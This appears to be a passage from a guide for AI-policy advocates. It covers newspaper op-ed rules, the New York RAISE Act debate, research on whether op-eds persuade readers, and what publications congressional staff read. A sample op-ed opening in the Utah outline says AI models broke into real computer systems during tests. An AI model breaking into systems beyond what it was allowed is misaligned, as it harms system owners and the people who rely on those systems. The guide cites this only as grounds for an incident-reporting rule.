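| Deseret News | Up to 700 words | Up to 200 words | Exclusive to the paper | Allowed for research and brainstorming, but not even a few generated sentences |
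| Los Angeles Times | About 750 words | No limit listed | Exclusive to the paper | Allowed for research, but no generated text |

Some papers prefer much shorter pieces. The Buffalo News limits its issues column, "Another Voice", to 460 words, and the Des Moines Register says that pieces of 300 to 500 words have the best chance of being published. Guest essays in The New York Times typically run from 800 to 1,200 words, and writers must supply an annotated copy for fact-checkers.

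Authors should normally send a finished draft. The Washington Examiner's *Guidelines for submitting an op-ed* (2026) has a good checklist for the cover note. The note should explain in a few sentences what the article argues and why it matters to the news, say who the author is, give the word count and a proposed headline, confirm that the article is exclusive, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The Inquirer accepts submissions only through its online form and wants links to sources, while the Deseret News wants the text in the body of an email. Banks asks authors to use the Star Tribune's shared inbox even if they know someone at the paper.

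Timing is harder because an author can offer an article to only one paper at a time. The Inquirer asks for five business days, after which the author may submit it elsewhere. The Deseret News tries to answer within a week, and the Star Tribune generally contacts successful authors within ten days. Two attempts can take more than two weeks. The Senate's policy window in September 2026 closed about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned, so an author who started writing that day could easily have missed it. The safest plan is to submit two or three weeks before a scheduled decision and tell the editor the date. If less than a week remains, a letter is more realistic.

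The editor will probably cut the article and may write a new headline. The author should accept most changes but check that the request, the legislator's name and the bill's name remain, and that any shortened sentences are still accurate. On the day the article appears, the author should email it to the legislative assistant who covers AI, with the request in one sentence and the proposed wording attached. If a committee aide is writing the bill's text, that aide should get the email too. The author shouldn't rely on the communications staff to pass the article on, because they may clip it for the member without telling the aide who would have to act on it.

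### Two op-eds on New York's AI bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill on the most powerful AI models, passed the legislature in June 2025 and went to Governor Kathy Hochul. Supporters and opponents used newspapers in the state to reach her.

On November 14, 2025, the Buffalo News published *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (2025) by Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, and Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers. The newspaper was a good choice because Buffalo is Governor Hochul's hometown. Spence's name helped more than Bores's, because everyone expected Bores to support his own bill, while a union leader showed a governor who would soon seek reelection that support went beyond people who work on technology. The piece was also well timed, since Hochul had not yet decided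 on the bill and proposed her changes about four weeks later.

The opening was weaker. Bores and Spence didn't say they supported the bill until the third paragraph, after one on the duties of public employees and another on the benefits and risks of AI. That is a long introduction for a column limited to 460 words.

Marc Alessi wrote against the RAISE Act in the Times Union of Albany, where legislators and Governor Hochul's staff work. He had served in the Assembly and ran the Business Incubator Association of New York State, so he could speak both as a former lawmaker and for new companies. His article, which a Long Island business site reprinted as *New York needs balance in AI*, cited the state's 400,000 high-tech workers and warned that such bills could drive talent elsewhere. Alessi borrowed Hochul's own description of AI as an "Erie Canal moment", which made it easier for her to agree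 with him. But he ended by asking her to "strike a balance", a request that almost any decision could satisfy. Asking her to veto the bill or remove a particular section would have been clearer.

Bores had a good answer to the warning about talent. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he argued that New York had already imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies, and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. But the piece appeared in Transformer, a specialist publication on AI, and the argument would have been more useful to the Times Union's readers.

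In December Hochul crossed out the bill's text and proposed wording almost identical to a California law, according to people who had seen the document, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After negotiations she signed a version that requires companies to report incidents, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Each side could claim part of the result, but neither can show that an op-ed produced it, because technology companies were lobbying heavily and Bores, the bill's sponsor, could press for it directly.

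### An outline for a Utah newspaper

Suppose the advocate who wants the 72-hour incident-reporting clause needs a Republican cosponsor on the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator John Curtis of Utah sits on the committee and, if he keeps his seat in January 2027, would be a reasonable target. In 2025 he voted with nearly every other senator to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, so the article can start from that vote.

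The newspaper is the Deseret News. The invented author runs computer security for a hospital in Ogden. She should submit the article in early January, while Commerce Committee staff are still writing the new chair's bill. The headline could be "Sen. Curtis should make AI companies report break-ins", and the article could open like this:

> Last summer, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests. I protect a hospital's computers in Ogden. The next time this happens, I want the government to know within three days, so it can warn hospitals like mine. Sen. John Curtis can help make that the law.

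The rest of the article, with approximate lengths, could run as follows:

1. **The hospital (130 words).** What happens on a ward when the computers go down, from a case the author dealt with herself.
2. **The incidents (170 words).** What the two companies disclosed, how long they took, and what they left out.
3. **The request (110 words).** Curtis should cosponsor the 72-hour clause, with the 2022 cyberattack law and California's reporting rule as precedents.
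4. **The objection (130 words).** A short answer to the worries about leaks and federal power.
5. **The ending (50 words).** Curtis's 2025 vote, and what he can do before the bill is introduced.

With the opening, this comes to about 640 words, under the limit of 700. Most of it is fact, because the Deseret News advises authors without a well-known name to aim for 80% fact or new information and 20% opinion. If an advocacy group helped the author write the article, the biography at the end should say so. If the companies report another incident before publication, she can replace the first sentence and keep the rest.

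### Undisclosed interests, ghostwriters and AI-written text

The Inquirer requires authors to disclose any lobbying or other effort to shape public policy, and any significant financial stake in the subject. That covers almost everyone who works for an AI safety organization. Disclosure rarely does much harm, since the Inquirer does not automatically reject authors with a conflict. But if a reporter discovers an undisclosed connection after publication, attention shifts to who arranged the article, and the legislator has a reason to ignore it.

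Ghostwriting is common, and editors often tolerate it. Abu-Fadel reported that Helen Jung of the Oregonian pointed out that newspapers already print articles communications staff write for executives and officials. The media critic Dan Kennedy would require such authors to disclose the ghostwriting. In *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026), Kennedy argued that a ghostwritten article deserves less weight if its supposed author could not be bothered to write it. An advocate can avoid most of the trouble by interviewing the signatory, letting that person write the first draft, and only editing it. The signatory must also be able to defend every claim when an aide calls. Sending one text to several papers under different names is much worse, because it breaks their exclusivity rules and looks deceptive.

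Text written by AI carries a greater risk, especially in an article about the dangers of AI. New York Focus' *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026) tested 54 op-eds by the state's elected officials with Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI-written text. Pangram flagged at least part of 28. Nine politicians acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, and none of the articles had disclosed it. One of the nine was State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a leading advocate of AI regulation, whose article called for rules on data centers. Her office said that one of several outside contributors had used AI, but that the office itself had not. A coalition co-writing an article should therefore ask every contributor whether they used AI.

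Writers can also turn to AI at the last minute. The New York Daily News asked Assembly member Landon Dais to cut more than 800 words from an article, and his staff used AI to do it. An author who writes to the paper's word limit from the start is less likely to be tempted to do the same.

National papers seem to publish less AI-written text, at least in guest articles. Albergotti reported that Pangram labeled 10 of 310 recent guest pieces in three national papers as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. The Wall Street Journal defended Druckenmiller after he said he wrote everything with AI, but a hospital worker in Ogden can't count on the same defense. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, then contacted opinion editors at 24 newspapers, and none of those who replied would follow the Journal's example.

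Editors are also checking more often for AI-generated text. The Denver Post screens letters and columns with a detector, and City & State, a New York political publication, plans to do the same with every op-ed after relying on the honor system. Capitol Weekly's *Submission Guidelines for Op-Eds* warn authors writing about California policy that its editors already do so. But Jung did not find detectors especially reliable, and Stanford research suggests that they sometimes mistake writing by non-native English speakers for AI-generated text. An author who keeps notes and early drafts can at least show an editor how the article developed.

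## Whether opinion pieces change minds

An op-ed can persuade readers, show an official's office that people in the state care about an issue, or make its author credible enough to get a meeting. Experiments have mostly measured persuasion, and they suggest that a good op-ed changes readers' minds. But one article reaches too few voters to put much pressure on a member of Congress, and the evidence that op-eds sway offices directly is much weaker.

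### An experiment with five op-eds

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested op-eds that had already appeared in national publications. The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each person to read one of five op-eds or nothing. Everyone then answered the same questions about all five subjects. The researchers repeated the questions after 10 and 30 days, without showing anyone the op-ed again. About 84% of the participants answered the second survey and 69% the third.

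The researchers ran a second experiment on people who work in or around policy. They emailed 32,498 journalists, academics, lobbyists, legislative staff and financial professionals, and 2,181 completed the survey. These participants were unpaid, because many government officials cannot accept gifts. The researchers expected a smaller sample, so they used only four of the op-eds, and they followed up only once, after 10 days.

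All five op-eds took libertarian positions. For each subject, the researchers chose one main question in advance and scored the answers on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers for views closer to the op-ed's. The table shows how far the readers' average answer moved compared with that of people who read nothing.

| Op-ed's argument | Publication | Shift among the public | Shift among policy professionals |
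|---|---|---|---|
| Users, not taxpayers in general, should pay for Amtrak | Newsweek | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Politicians bully scientists who doubt climate alarms | The Wall Street Journal | 0.43 | Not tested |
| A flat tax should replace the tax code | The Wall Street Journal | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Veterans should get vouchers for private health insurance | The New York Times | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Wall Street benefits the public | USA Today | 0.92 | 0.79 |

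Coppock and colleagues put the effect at about half a point. That is large for an article that took two to four minutes to read, but reading one did not always turn opponents into supporters. On trust in Wall Street bankers, people who read nothing averaged 2.6 out of 7, while those who read the op-ed averaged 3.5, which still indicates distrust. The op-eds had almost no effect on subjects they did not discuss.

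The researchers also estimated how many people had come to agree with the author. They combined several questions on each subject and counted everyone who scored above the middle of the group not shown an op-ed as agreeing. By this measure, an op-ed raised agreement by 20 percentage points among the public and by 12 among the professionals. The researchers had not originally planned to use this measure, and the result depends on the cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the increases were 13 and 6 points.

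In the public sample, Republicans moved toward the author's view by 0.88 points on average and Democrats by 0.58. The shift in both parties is encouraging for an advocate who needs readers from each.

About half of the effect had disappeared by day 10. The researchers expected it to keep shrinking, but in the public sample it was about the same on day 30 as on day 10. They think an article briefly makes certain considerations easier to recall and also teaches readers something, and that only what readers learn lasts. If they are right, an op-ed on AI should give readers facts they didn't have, such as what happened in a security incident, because the effect of a frightening phrase will probably fade within days.

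### How far to trust the result

Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also paid for the participants' rewards. Cato scholars wrote four of the five op-eds, and Senator Rand Paul wrote the fifth. Cato had a stake in the result because its scholars published 944 op-eds in 2015. But it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found, and they registered most of their analyses before running them. Random assignment also makes it hard for a sponsor to bias the result. The choice of articles is a bigger limitation, because national editors had accepted all five, so they may be more persuasive than a typical op-ed.

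*Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a note on Coppock's website, lists ten mistakes in the article. Seven are places where the text didn't match the tables, including sample sizes that were slightly too low and an overstated level of statistical significance. The tables were correct. The other three mistakes are in the list of references. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the researchers gave participants an op-ed to read. Newspaper readers skip articles that look dull or that they expect to disagree with, and may see a reply the next day. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may therefore be an upper bound. They also describe an experiment by Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan, who randomly gave Virginia residents subscriptions to the Washington Post, the Washington Times or neither. Gerber and colleagues found little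 change in what people knew or thought about political events, although both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor.

*Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that people avoided news outlets they had never heard of, but that unfamiliar local outlets changed readers' opinions about as much as established national ones did. This suggests that advocates can persuade readers as well through a metropolitan paper as through a famous one, provided people open the article. An outlet's reputation may matter more on some subjects than on others. In *When Do Sources Persuade*, researchers invented a news outlet and varied how credible it seemed before people read its op-eds. They found some evidence that credibility made the op-eds more persuasive on more partisan topics, but it made no difference on a less political one.

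None of these experiments used an op-ed about AI safety. Most voters have probably never heard an argument about incident reporting, so their opinions should be fairly easy to change, though an opponent's op-ed could change them back just as easily.

### How many minds one article changes

Coppock and colleagues also estimated the cost of changing a reader's mind by dividing the cost of an op-ed by the number of readers it persuades. Ghostwriting and placing an article costs $5,000 to $25,000, according to their informal inquiries, and they assumed that an op-ed in a large national outlet gets about 400,000 readers. In the best case, a $5,000 article persuades 20% of them, at about 6 cents per reader persuaded. In a more cautious case, the article costs $50,000, reaches 200,000 people and persuades 10%, at $2.50 each. They considered 50 cents to $3 a reasonable range.

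These figures depend partly on guesses. The researchers had circulation numbers, but they assumed that one in four readers of the opinion pages reads any given op-ed. They also used the effect measured immediately after reading. Counting only the half that lasted would roughly double the cost.

An advocate usually cares about one official's constituents, who may be only a small share of a newspaper's readers. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) gives an example from Missouri. Many people in the state's northwestern congressional district read the Kansas City Star, but only 18% of the Star's readers lived there. The much smaller St. Joseph News-Press had 93% of its readers in the district.

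The table uses those shares to compare the two papers, alongside the op-ed for Senator John Curtis that the hospital security chief in Ogden might place in the Deseret News. The readership figures and the share of Deseret News readers who live in Utah are invented. The calculation assumes that half of the 20-point increase in agreement lasts.

| | Deseret News, for a Utah senator | Kansas City Star, for a House member | St. Joseph News-Press, for the same House member |
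|---|---|---|---|
| People who read the op-ed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Share who live in the state or district | 90% | 18% | 93% |
| Readers who are constituents | 18,000 | 3,600 | 3,720 |
| Additional people who agree after reading | 3,600 | 720 | 744 |
| Additional people who agree a month later | 1,800 | 360 | 372 |
| Share of all adult constituents | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The small newspaper has a fifth as many readers as the large one but does as well. An advocate who wants to reach a House member should therefore first consider where a newspaper's readers live, then how many it has.

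The last row matters more. Even on generous assumptions, the op-ed changes the opinion of fewer than one adult in a thousand, too few for any poll to detect. If ordinary readers are half as persuadable as the people in the experiment, the lasting gain in Utah is 900 people, few of whom will choose a senator because of a reporting clause. Coppock and colleagues similarly calculated that a successful national op-ed might move public opinion by 0.02 percentage points.

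Persuasion could still matter a great deal if one of the readers is the aide writing the bill. The professionals in the second experiment included congressional staff, and agreement in that sample rose by 12 points. Taken literally, that gives the op-ed about a one-in-eight chance of persuading such an aide. But fewer than 7% of the people invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually willing to listen. Emailing the article to the right aide is worthwhile even if the chance is smaller, because it costs nothing.

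### News coverage can start a discussion without changing opinions

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) tested whether articles get people talking. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, many left-leaning, such as The Nation, Truthout and Ms. Magazine. For each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on the same subject, such as an aspect of immigration. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject, then flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. They ran 35 of these experiments across 11 policy areas and counted posts on Twitter.

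After the outlets published, discussion of the broad policy area rose by a total of 13,166 posts over the six days the researchers tracked, or 62.7% of a normal day's volume. That averages about 10% a day, which is striking for such small outlets, but the effect didn't last. Visits to the articles had fallen by almost 96% by the sixth day.

The outlets in the experiment published at the same time on the same subject, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a lone op-ed. A coalition that can place pieces in three papers in a state might do better to aim for the same week, with a different author and text for each. That week should be just before a decision, since the attention will be gone soon afterwards.

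King later worked on a study with less encouraging results for people who hope coverage will change opinions. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of about 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Volunteers browsed what looked like the normal homepage. Some saw a short, true news item, such as a report that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row. Others saw a false version in which crime had risen. The researchers corrected the false reports afterwards.

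The items had a large effect on people's factual beliefs. Among those who read the true story about crime, 68.5% said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who read the false one. The same text also changed beliefs when it appeared as sponsored content from an invented website, with a difference of 23.7 percentage points. But the stories had almost no effect on how safe people felt or on whether they supported facial recognition in public places. The experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results.

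The German study is compatible with King's earlier one, because people can talk more about a subject without changing their position on it. It also conflicts less with the op-ed experiments than it first appears to. The German items were a few sentences long and reported a statistic, and the researchers then asked about policies the items did not mention. Coppock and colleagues used full-length arguments and asked about the subjects they covered, and they too found little effect on anything else.

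A reader who learns that an AI model broke into a computer system may still have no opinion about a 72-hour reporting rule. An advocate who wants readers to support the rule can't rely on news coverage of the incident alone. The article has to explain why the incident shows the rule is needed.

There is also some evidence from a real newspaper. *Home Style Opinion* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2021) studied a local California paper that dropped national politics from its opinion page and filled the space with local writers and issues. It found that politically engaged people afterwards felt less distant from members of the other party than they otherwise would have. But the whole page had changed, and the change affected how readers felt about each other, not which policies they wanted.

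### Local coverage and how legislators behave

Local news can also affect officials directly, because they know that voters may read about what they do. This is hard to study, since energetic representatives attract more coverage. To separate the two effects, Snyder and Strömberg used the mismatch between newspaper markets and district borders. A newspaper writes more about a representative when more of its readers live in the district, so when a state redraws its districts, coverage of the representative in a given county can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the representative's work.

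They first counted articles in 161 newspapers to confirm that coverage followed readership. They then compared places where newspaper markets matched congressional districts closely with places where they matched poorly, using data mostly from the early 1980s to 2004. Going from the worst match to the best improved voters' ability to name a House candidate by about as much as going from a grade-school education to some college. Representatives from well-covered districts testified at congressional hearings about 46% more often, or 1.5 extra times per two-year Congress. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was about a quarter smaller in those districts.

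The evidence on federal spending and committee assignments is less solid. Well-covered counties received about 10% more federal spending per person, but when Snyder and Strömberg looked at changes from redistricting, the effect shrank to between 3% and 5% and was only weakly significant. They found only weak evidence that coverage affects which committees members join, and the version they published in 2010 still qualified that finding with "perhaps".

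These results support the assumption that members of Congress care what local papers print about them, but they do not show that an op-ed has the same effect. Snyder and Strömberg measured years of coverage, most of it news, when local papers had many more readers than they do now. The typical paper in their data printed about 100 articles a year on a representative, and one op-ed adds very little to that. An advocate might get more from persuading a local reporter to cover how the member votes on AI bills, since voters could then hold the member accountable for those votes.

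State legislators usually get much less attention than members of Congress. According to Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics*, a researcher named Myers applied the same method to state legislatures and found the same link between coverage and where a newspaper's readers live. An advocate working on a state bill should also check how much of a newspaper's readership lives in the legislator's district.

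### How congressional staff rate op-eds

If an op-ed influences an office mainly as a sign of local concern, the staff who read it should have some idea of how much it matters. In March 2019 the Public Affairs Council, a professional association, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 87 congressional staff how much various communications influence a member's position on legislation. The table gives some of their answers, from the *National Tracking Poll* (2019).

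| Communication | Very influential | Somewhat influential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents' visits in Washington | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Reports from prominent think tanks | 22% | 59% | 81% |
| Constituents' postal mail | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Constituents' emails | 17% | 60% | 77% |
| Op-eds | 20% | 49% | 69% |
| Letters to the editor | 15% | 46% | 61% |

Visits to district offices did about as well as visits in Washington, at 81%. In-person meetings with constituents also ranked highest in surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, according to an article in TribLive.

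The poll suggests that op-eds matter, but less than a visit. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because staff reported what they believed had influenced their bosses, and nobody compared offices that saw an op-ed with similar offices that did not. Aides can easily misjudge this influence, just as senior aides have badly misjudged their constituents' views on gun control and the minimum wage. They also have a reason to say that constituents matter most, since that is how representation is supposed to work.

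The details of the poll are reasons for more caution. A majority of the staff rated all 13 types of communication as influential, even social media posts, so the answers do not distinguish well between them. The Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019) gives a margin of error of 7 points, but for a larger group that included 86 federal employees. For 87 people it would be about 10. A quarter of the larger group were staff assistants, who may never have seen a member decide how to vote. The question also grouped local and national newspapers together, so it does not show which kind an office takes more seriously.

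Even so, the comparison between op-eds and letters is useful, because the gap is only eight points and letters are easier to place. For an advocate who only wants to show an office that people in the district care about a bill, several letters are probably a better use of time than an op-ed. RESULTS says that when three to five different letters on one issue appear in a week, staff assume that each writer speaks for hundreds of other people. It cites recent academic research but doesn't identify a study behind that number, so the advice to coordinate letters is more reliable than the figure.

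An op-ed still has the advantage when the request needs explaining. Lawmakers also routinely circulate op-eds during debates to persuade their colleagues, according to research by Bob Sommer and John Maycroft that Coppock and colleagues cite. A senator who already supports the clause could use the article this way, which is another reason to send it to friendly offices.

### Getting a meeting

An op-ed may also help its author gain access to policymakers. RESULTS tells its volunteers that once a member of Congress has seen their names in the local paper, the office will know at the next meeting that they "mean business". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also thought that press coverage helped it reach policymakers. This is reasonable, because aides must quickly decide which strangers to meet, and a published article shows that an editor thought the author worth printing. But people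 who can get an op-ed published often have titles and contacts that would get them meetings anyway, so a few success stories cannot show that the article helped.

The benefit of an op-ed probably depends on who writes it. In the Public Affairs Council's poll, 83% of the congressional staff said their boss would be likely to meet a chief executive whose company provides jobs in the district or state, so that executive does not need an op-ed to get a meeting. A researcher unknown to the office has more to gain, especially one from another state who cannot ask for a meeting as a constituent.

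The security chief in Ogden is in between. Her job and her home in Utah already give Curtis's staff a good reason to see her, so she should request the meeting when she submits the op-ed, without waiting to hear from the newspaper. If the op-ed is published first, she can mention it when she follows up. If the newspaper rejects it, she can cut the draft to a page and bring it to the meeting.

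## Publications that policy staff read

An op-ed can show an office that voters care about AI, but it has little room for the details of a bill, which aides get elsewhere. On the same day, an aide might check a newsletter for committee meeting times, read a policy journal to understand a legal dispute, and ask Congress's own researchers for background. An advocate should choose a publication by what the aide will use it for. A warning about Thursday's markup should go to a newsletter if the journal needs a week to review a draft. An argument about liability law is better suited to a journal, since a newsletter about the day's votes has no space for it.

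### What congressional staff use before a vote

The most detailed evidence is old. National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2017) reports an online survey, conducted that May and June, of 1,190 people who worked on policy in Washington, including 154 on Capitol Hill. The survey covered three stages of preparing for a critical vote, and the table shows how many of the Capitol Hill staff used each resource at each stage. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the part of the Library of Congress that does research for members and committees.

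| Resource | To get up to speed | To form an opinion | To influence others |
|---|---|---|---|
| News publications and websites | 71% | 51% | 48% |
| Congressional Research Service | 50% | 71% | 40% |
| Research reports and white papers | 30% | 73% | 42% |
| Infographics and charts | 37% | 30% | 38% |
| Social media | 34% | 14% | 44% |
| Events and briefings | 26% | 44% | 25% |
| Lobbyists | 30% | 35% | 19% |

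Staff relied most on news when they started on an issue and on research when they formed an opinion. Only 14% used email newsletters to form an opinion. An advocate who gets a sentence into a newsletter has therefore alerted staff to developments on an issue, but still needs to send them something longer to help them form an opinion.

The sample included only 154 Capitol Hill staff, so gaps of a few points mean little, and reading habits have changed since 2017. The larger gaps are more believable because they match what each resource is good for. Among the same staff, 56% trusted think tanks as a source of Washington information, but only 16% trusted associations or nonprofits. Staff may take a campaign group more seriously if a university or think tank publishes the research it relies on.

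National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2016) surveyed 1,115 people, including 122 on Capitol Hill. In every age group, more people than in 2015 said they sought out associations' material because it simplified complex information. Respondents found long PDF reports frustrating. National Journal advised organizations to break such reports into smaller pieces and to write titles that let readers judge whether a piece will answer their question.

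National Journal sells its *Washington in the Information Age* research to organizations that want to influence the people it surveys. The 2022 report cost $3,750.

### Choosing an outlet

The table compares the main kinds of outlet. Most of the lead times are rough estimates.

| Outlet | What readers use it for | What an outsider can offer | Length and lead time | Requests it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
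| Capitol Hill newsletters and news sites | Learning what will happen today | A tip or a quote | A sentence or two; hours | Support for a clause before a scheduled vote |
| Trade press | Following one agency or industry | A tip, data or a commentary | A quote or short article; days | A change to an agency's form, budget or contracts |
| Policy journals | Working out a position | A pitch, then a full article | 600 to 2,500 words; a week or more | A clause that needs legal or technical argument |
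| AI newsletters | Keeping up with AI policy | New research, sometimes a guest article | A link or a paragraph; days | Agreement among specialists on one version of a request |
| Official research | Neutral background | Evidence for an analyst | A few pages; months | A fact or option that every office should have |

The best-known daily newsletters are Politico Playbook, Politico Influence and Punchbowl News AM, according to PR Daily's *By the Numbers*. Staff reporters write them, so an outsider can appear in them only by giving a reporter something new. A few news sites about Congress, such as The Hill, publish opinion articles by outsiders.

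The trade press has fewer readers than the general press, but a larger share of them work on the subject. FedScoop, for example, covers technology in federal agencies. If the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a form for reporting AI incidents, a FedScoop article about a flaw in the form could reach officials able to fix it, though few members of Congress would notice.

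Policy journals take the most work. Lawfare covers law and national security, and its *Editorial Guidelines* ask for legal or policy analysis that treats opposing views fairly. The editors do not want a "grand-theory piece with a side of legal doctrine". That rules out a general essay on whether AI will escape human control, but an article on which agency could lawfully order a test of an AI system would fit.

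War on the Rocks covers defense and foreign affairs. Its editors want pitches of 200 words or fewer and first respond within three days, according to its *Writer portal*. They turn down most pitches, and its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* say they may also reject a full draft they asked for. They can often suggest another publication.

War on the Rocks also runs Cogs of War, which covers technology, industry and finance. *Contribute to Cogs of War* asks for 1,500 to 2,000 words, with links instead of footnotes and no bullet points. Authors may not use AI to write the draft, including Grammarly's AI writing assistant. Outside experts sometimes review submissions, which takes at least a few days.

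Two publications at West Point, the US Army's academy, are alternatives for military subjects. Modern War Institute's *Submission Guidelines* allow 600 to 2,500 words on modern warfare. Articles of War's *Submissions Guidelines* allow about 800 to 2,000 words on the law of armed conflict, and its editors accept unsolicited finished drafts.

Advocates can also benefit from reading AI newsletters. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a June 2025 issue of Transformer, followed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws through the Senate's procedures and named the Republicans who disliked it. It listed Senator John Curtis of Utah as uncertain shortly before he voted to remove the moratorium. Anyone with a contact in Utah could have acted on that information. Publishing in a specialist newsletter works better for settling an argument among people who already follow AI than for reaching a senator who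 doesn't.

Nobody outside the government can submit an article to CRS or to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, but analysts at both need evidence. CRS reports usually name their authors, so an advocate can send them a new dataset or point out an error. The message should contain no campaign material, because CRS does not recommend policies and has to satisfy both parties. GAO mostly examines subjects that a committee leader requests or a law requires. An advocate who doubts that the Center has enough staff to read incident reports could ask a committee leader to request a review. The review may take a year or more, which is too slow for a bill already in markup, but it could inform a later one.

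### Newer surveys of Washington readers

Public affairs firms have produced most of the recent surveys. They sell advice on reaching policymakers, so they benefit when the results make reaching them look complicated. The "insiders" they survey include lobbyists and other professionals as well as government staff.

Avoq (2024), one of these firms, surveyed more than 200 insiders and found that 65% read email newsletters every day, down from about 75% a year earlier, and 74% used LinkedIn daily. According to PR Daily's account of the survey, 41% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats trusted the Wall Street Journal most, while 10% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose the New York Times.

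In 2026 the public affairs firm DCI and the polling firm Victory Phones surveyed 400 people for We Ask DC, drawn from a list of more than 20,000 they considered influential. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* reports that 53% thought social media had passed traditional media in shaping politics and policy, while 18% thought traditional media still had more influence. Although 75% used social media regularly, only 9% trusted it most. The margin of error was 4.85 points.

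The 53% is weak evidence that a post changes policy, because people can believe that social media influences others while distrusting it themselves. A post can still lead an aide to a more reliable source. In National Journal's 2017 survey, 72% of the Capitol Hill staff who used social media for work said they would likely follow an organization that released research of interest to their member. Only 31% said the same of one that criticized the member.

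Avoq's later surveys separate supporters of Trump's MAGA movement from other Republicans. Avoq's *LinkedIn emerges as the only shared platform* (2025) concluded that insiders care more about who delivers a message than which outlet carries it. In Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026), Democrats favored news sites, Republicans favored newsletters, and MAGA insiders favored X and search engines. The commentator Ezra Klein had the most followers among Democrats, Jake Sherman of Punchbowl News among Republicans, and Elon Musk among MAGA insiders. Avoq's announcement gives no sample size, so these rankings are only a rough guide.

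The same report says that 96% of insiders use AI tools, and that Republicans are more willing than Democrats to use them for research and summaries. But in the We Ask DC survey, only 4% had high confidence in the accuracy of AI-generated news and policy information. Some aides will probably read an AI summary of a long report before, or instead of, opening it. Authors can test their reports in a few AI models before publishing, and if the summaries leave out the request or an important caveat, they can move it nearer the top.

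### How the parties cite research

Democrats and Republicans also differ in how much research they cite and in which research they cite. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025) analyzed citations in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and in 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from Republican-controlled committees. Publications from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite one as those from right-leaning think tanks.

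The two sides rarely cited the same papers. Both cited only 5% to 6% of the papers, about half the share expected if party made no difference. Many papers had only one citation, so both sides couldn't have cited them, but a gap remained when these papers were excluded. Among papers cited at least twice in Congress, both parties had cited 31.1%, compared with the 58.7% expected by chance.

Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles to check whether the parties were simply working on different subjects. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on how it affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on jobs. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents.

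The researchers also surveyed about 3,500 political professionals, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96.0% trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to rate the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body, as very trustworthy on policy (61.2%, compared with 22.8% of Republicans).

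The hearing documents include witnesses' written statements, so the citations partly reflect whom a committee invites. People may also cite research to justify decisions they have already made. Scientists lean Democratic, which could give Democrats more papers that suit them. Two progressive groups, Data for Progress and Tides Advocacy, helped fund the study, although the researchers have published their data and code.

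AI research may be especially unlikely to be cited by both political sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both sides cited the same computer science papers at only 20% to 25% of the rate expected by chance, compared with about 50% for economics papers. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older and more prominent among scientists, and were less likely to be preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Much AI safety research is new and appears first as a preprint.

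Think tank documents that cited papers also cited by the other political side received 36.9% more citations in later policy documents, and those from think tanks on the right received 65.0% more. This correlation may not be causal, since better documents may both choose better evidence and attract more readers. But looking for such papers takes an afternoon and could make a memo more persuasive.

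A memo that cites only research on catastrophic risk may give a Republican aide little to use with a member who worries about costs or China. Adding evidence on what a test would cost a small developer, or on how it would protect military systems, can help with that member without weakening the case to a Democrat.

Demand for research will probably rise in January 2027. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained an average of 196 more scientific citations over the next two years. But most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, so evidence that persuades only Democrats won't be enough.

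### From a paper to a memo and an article

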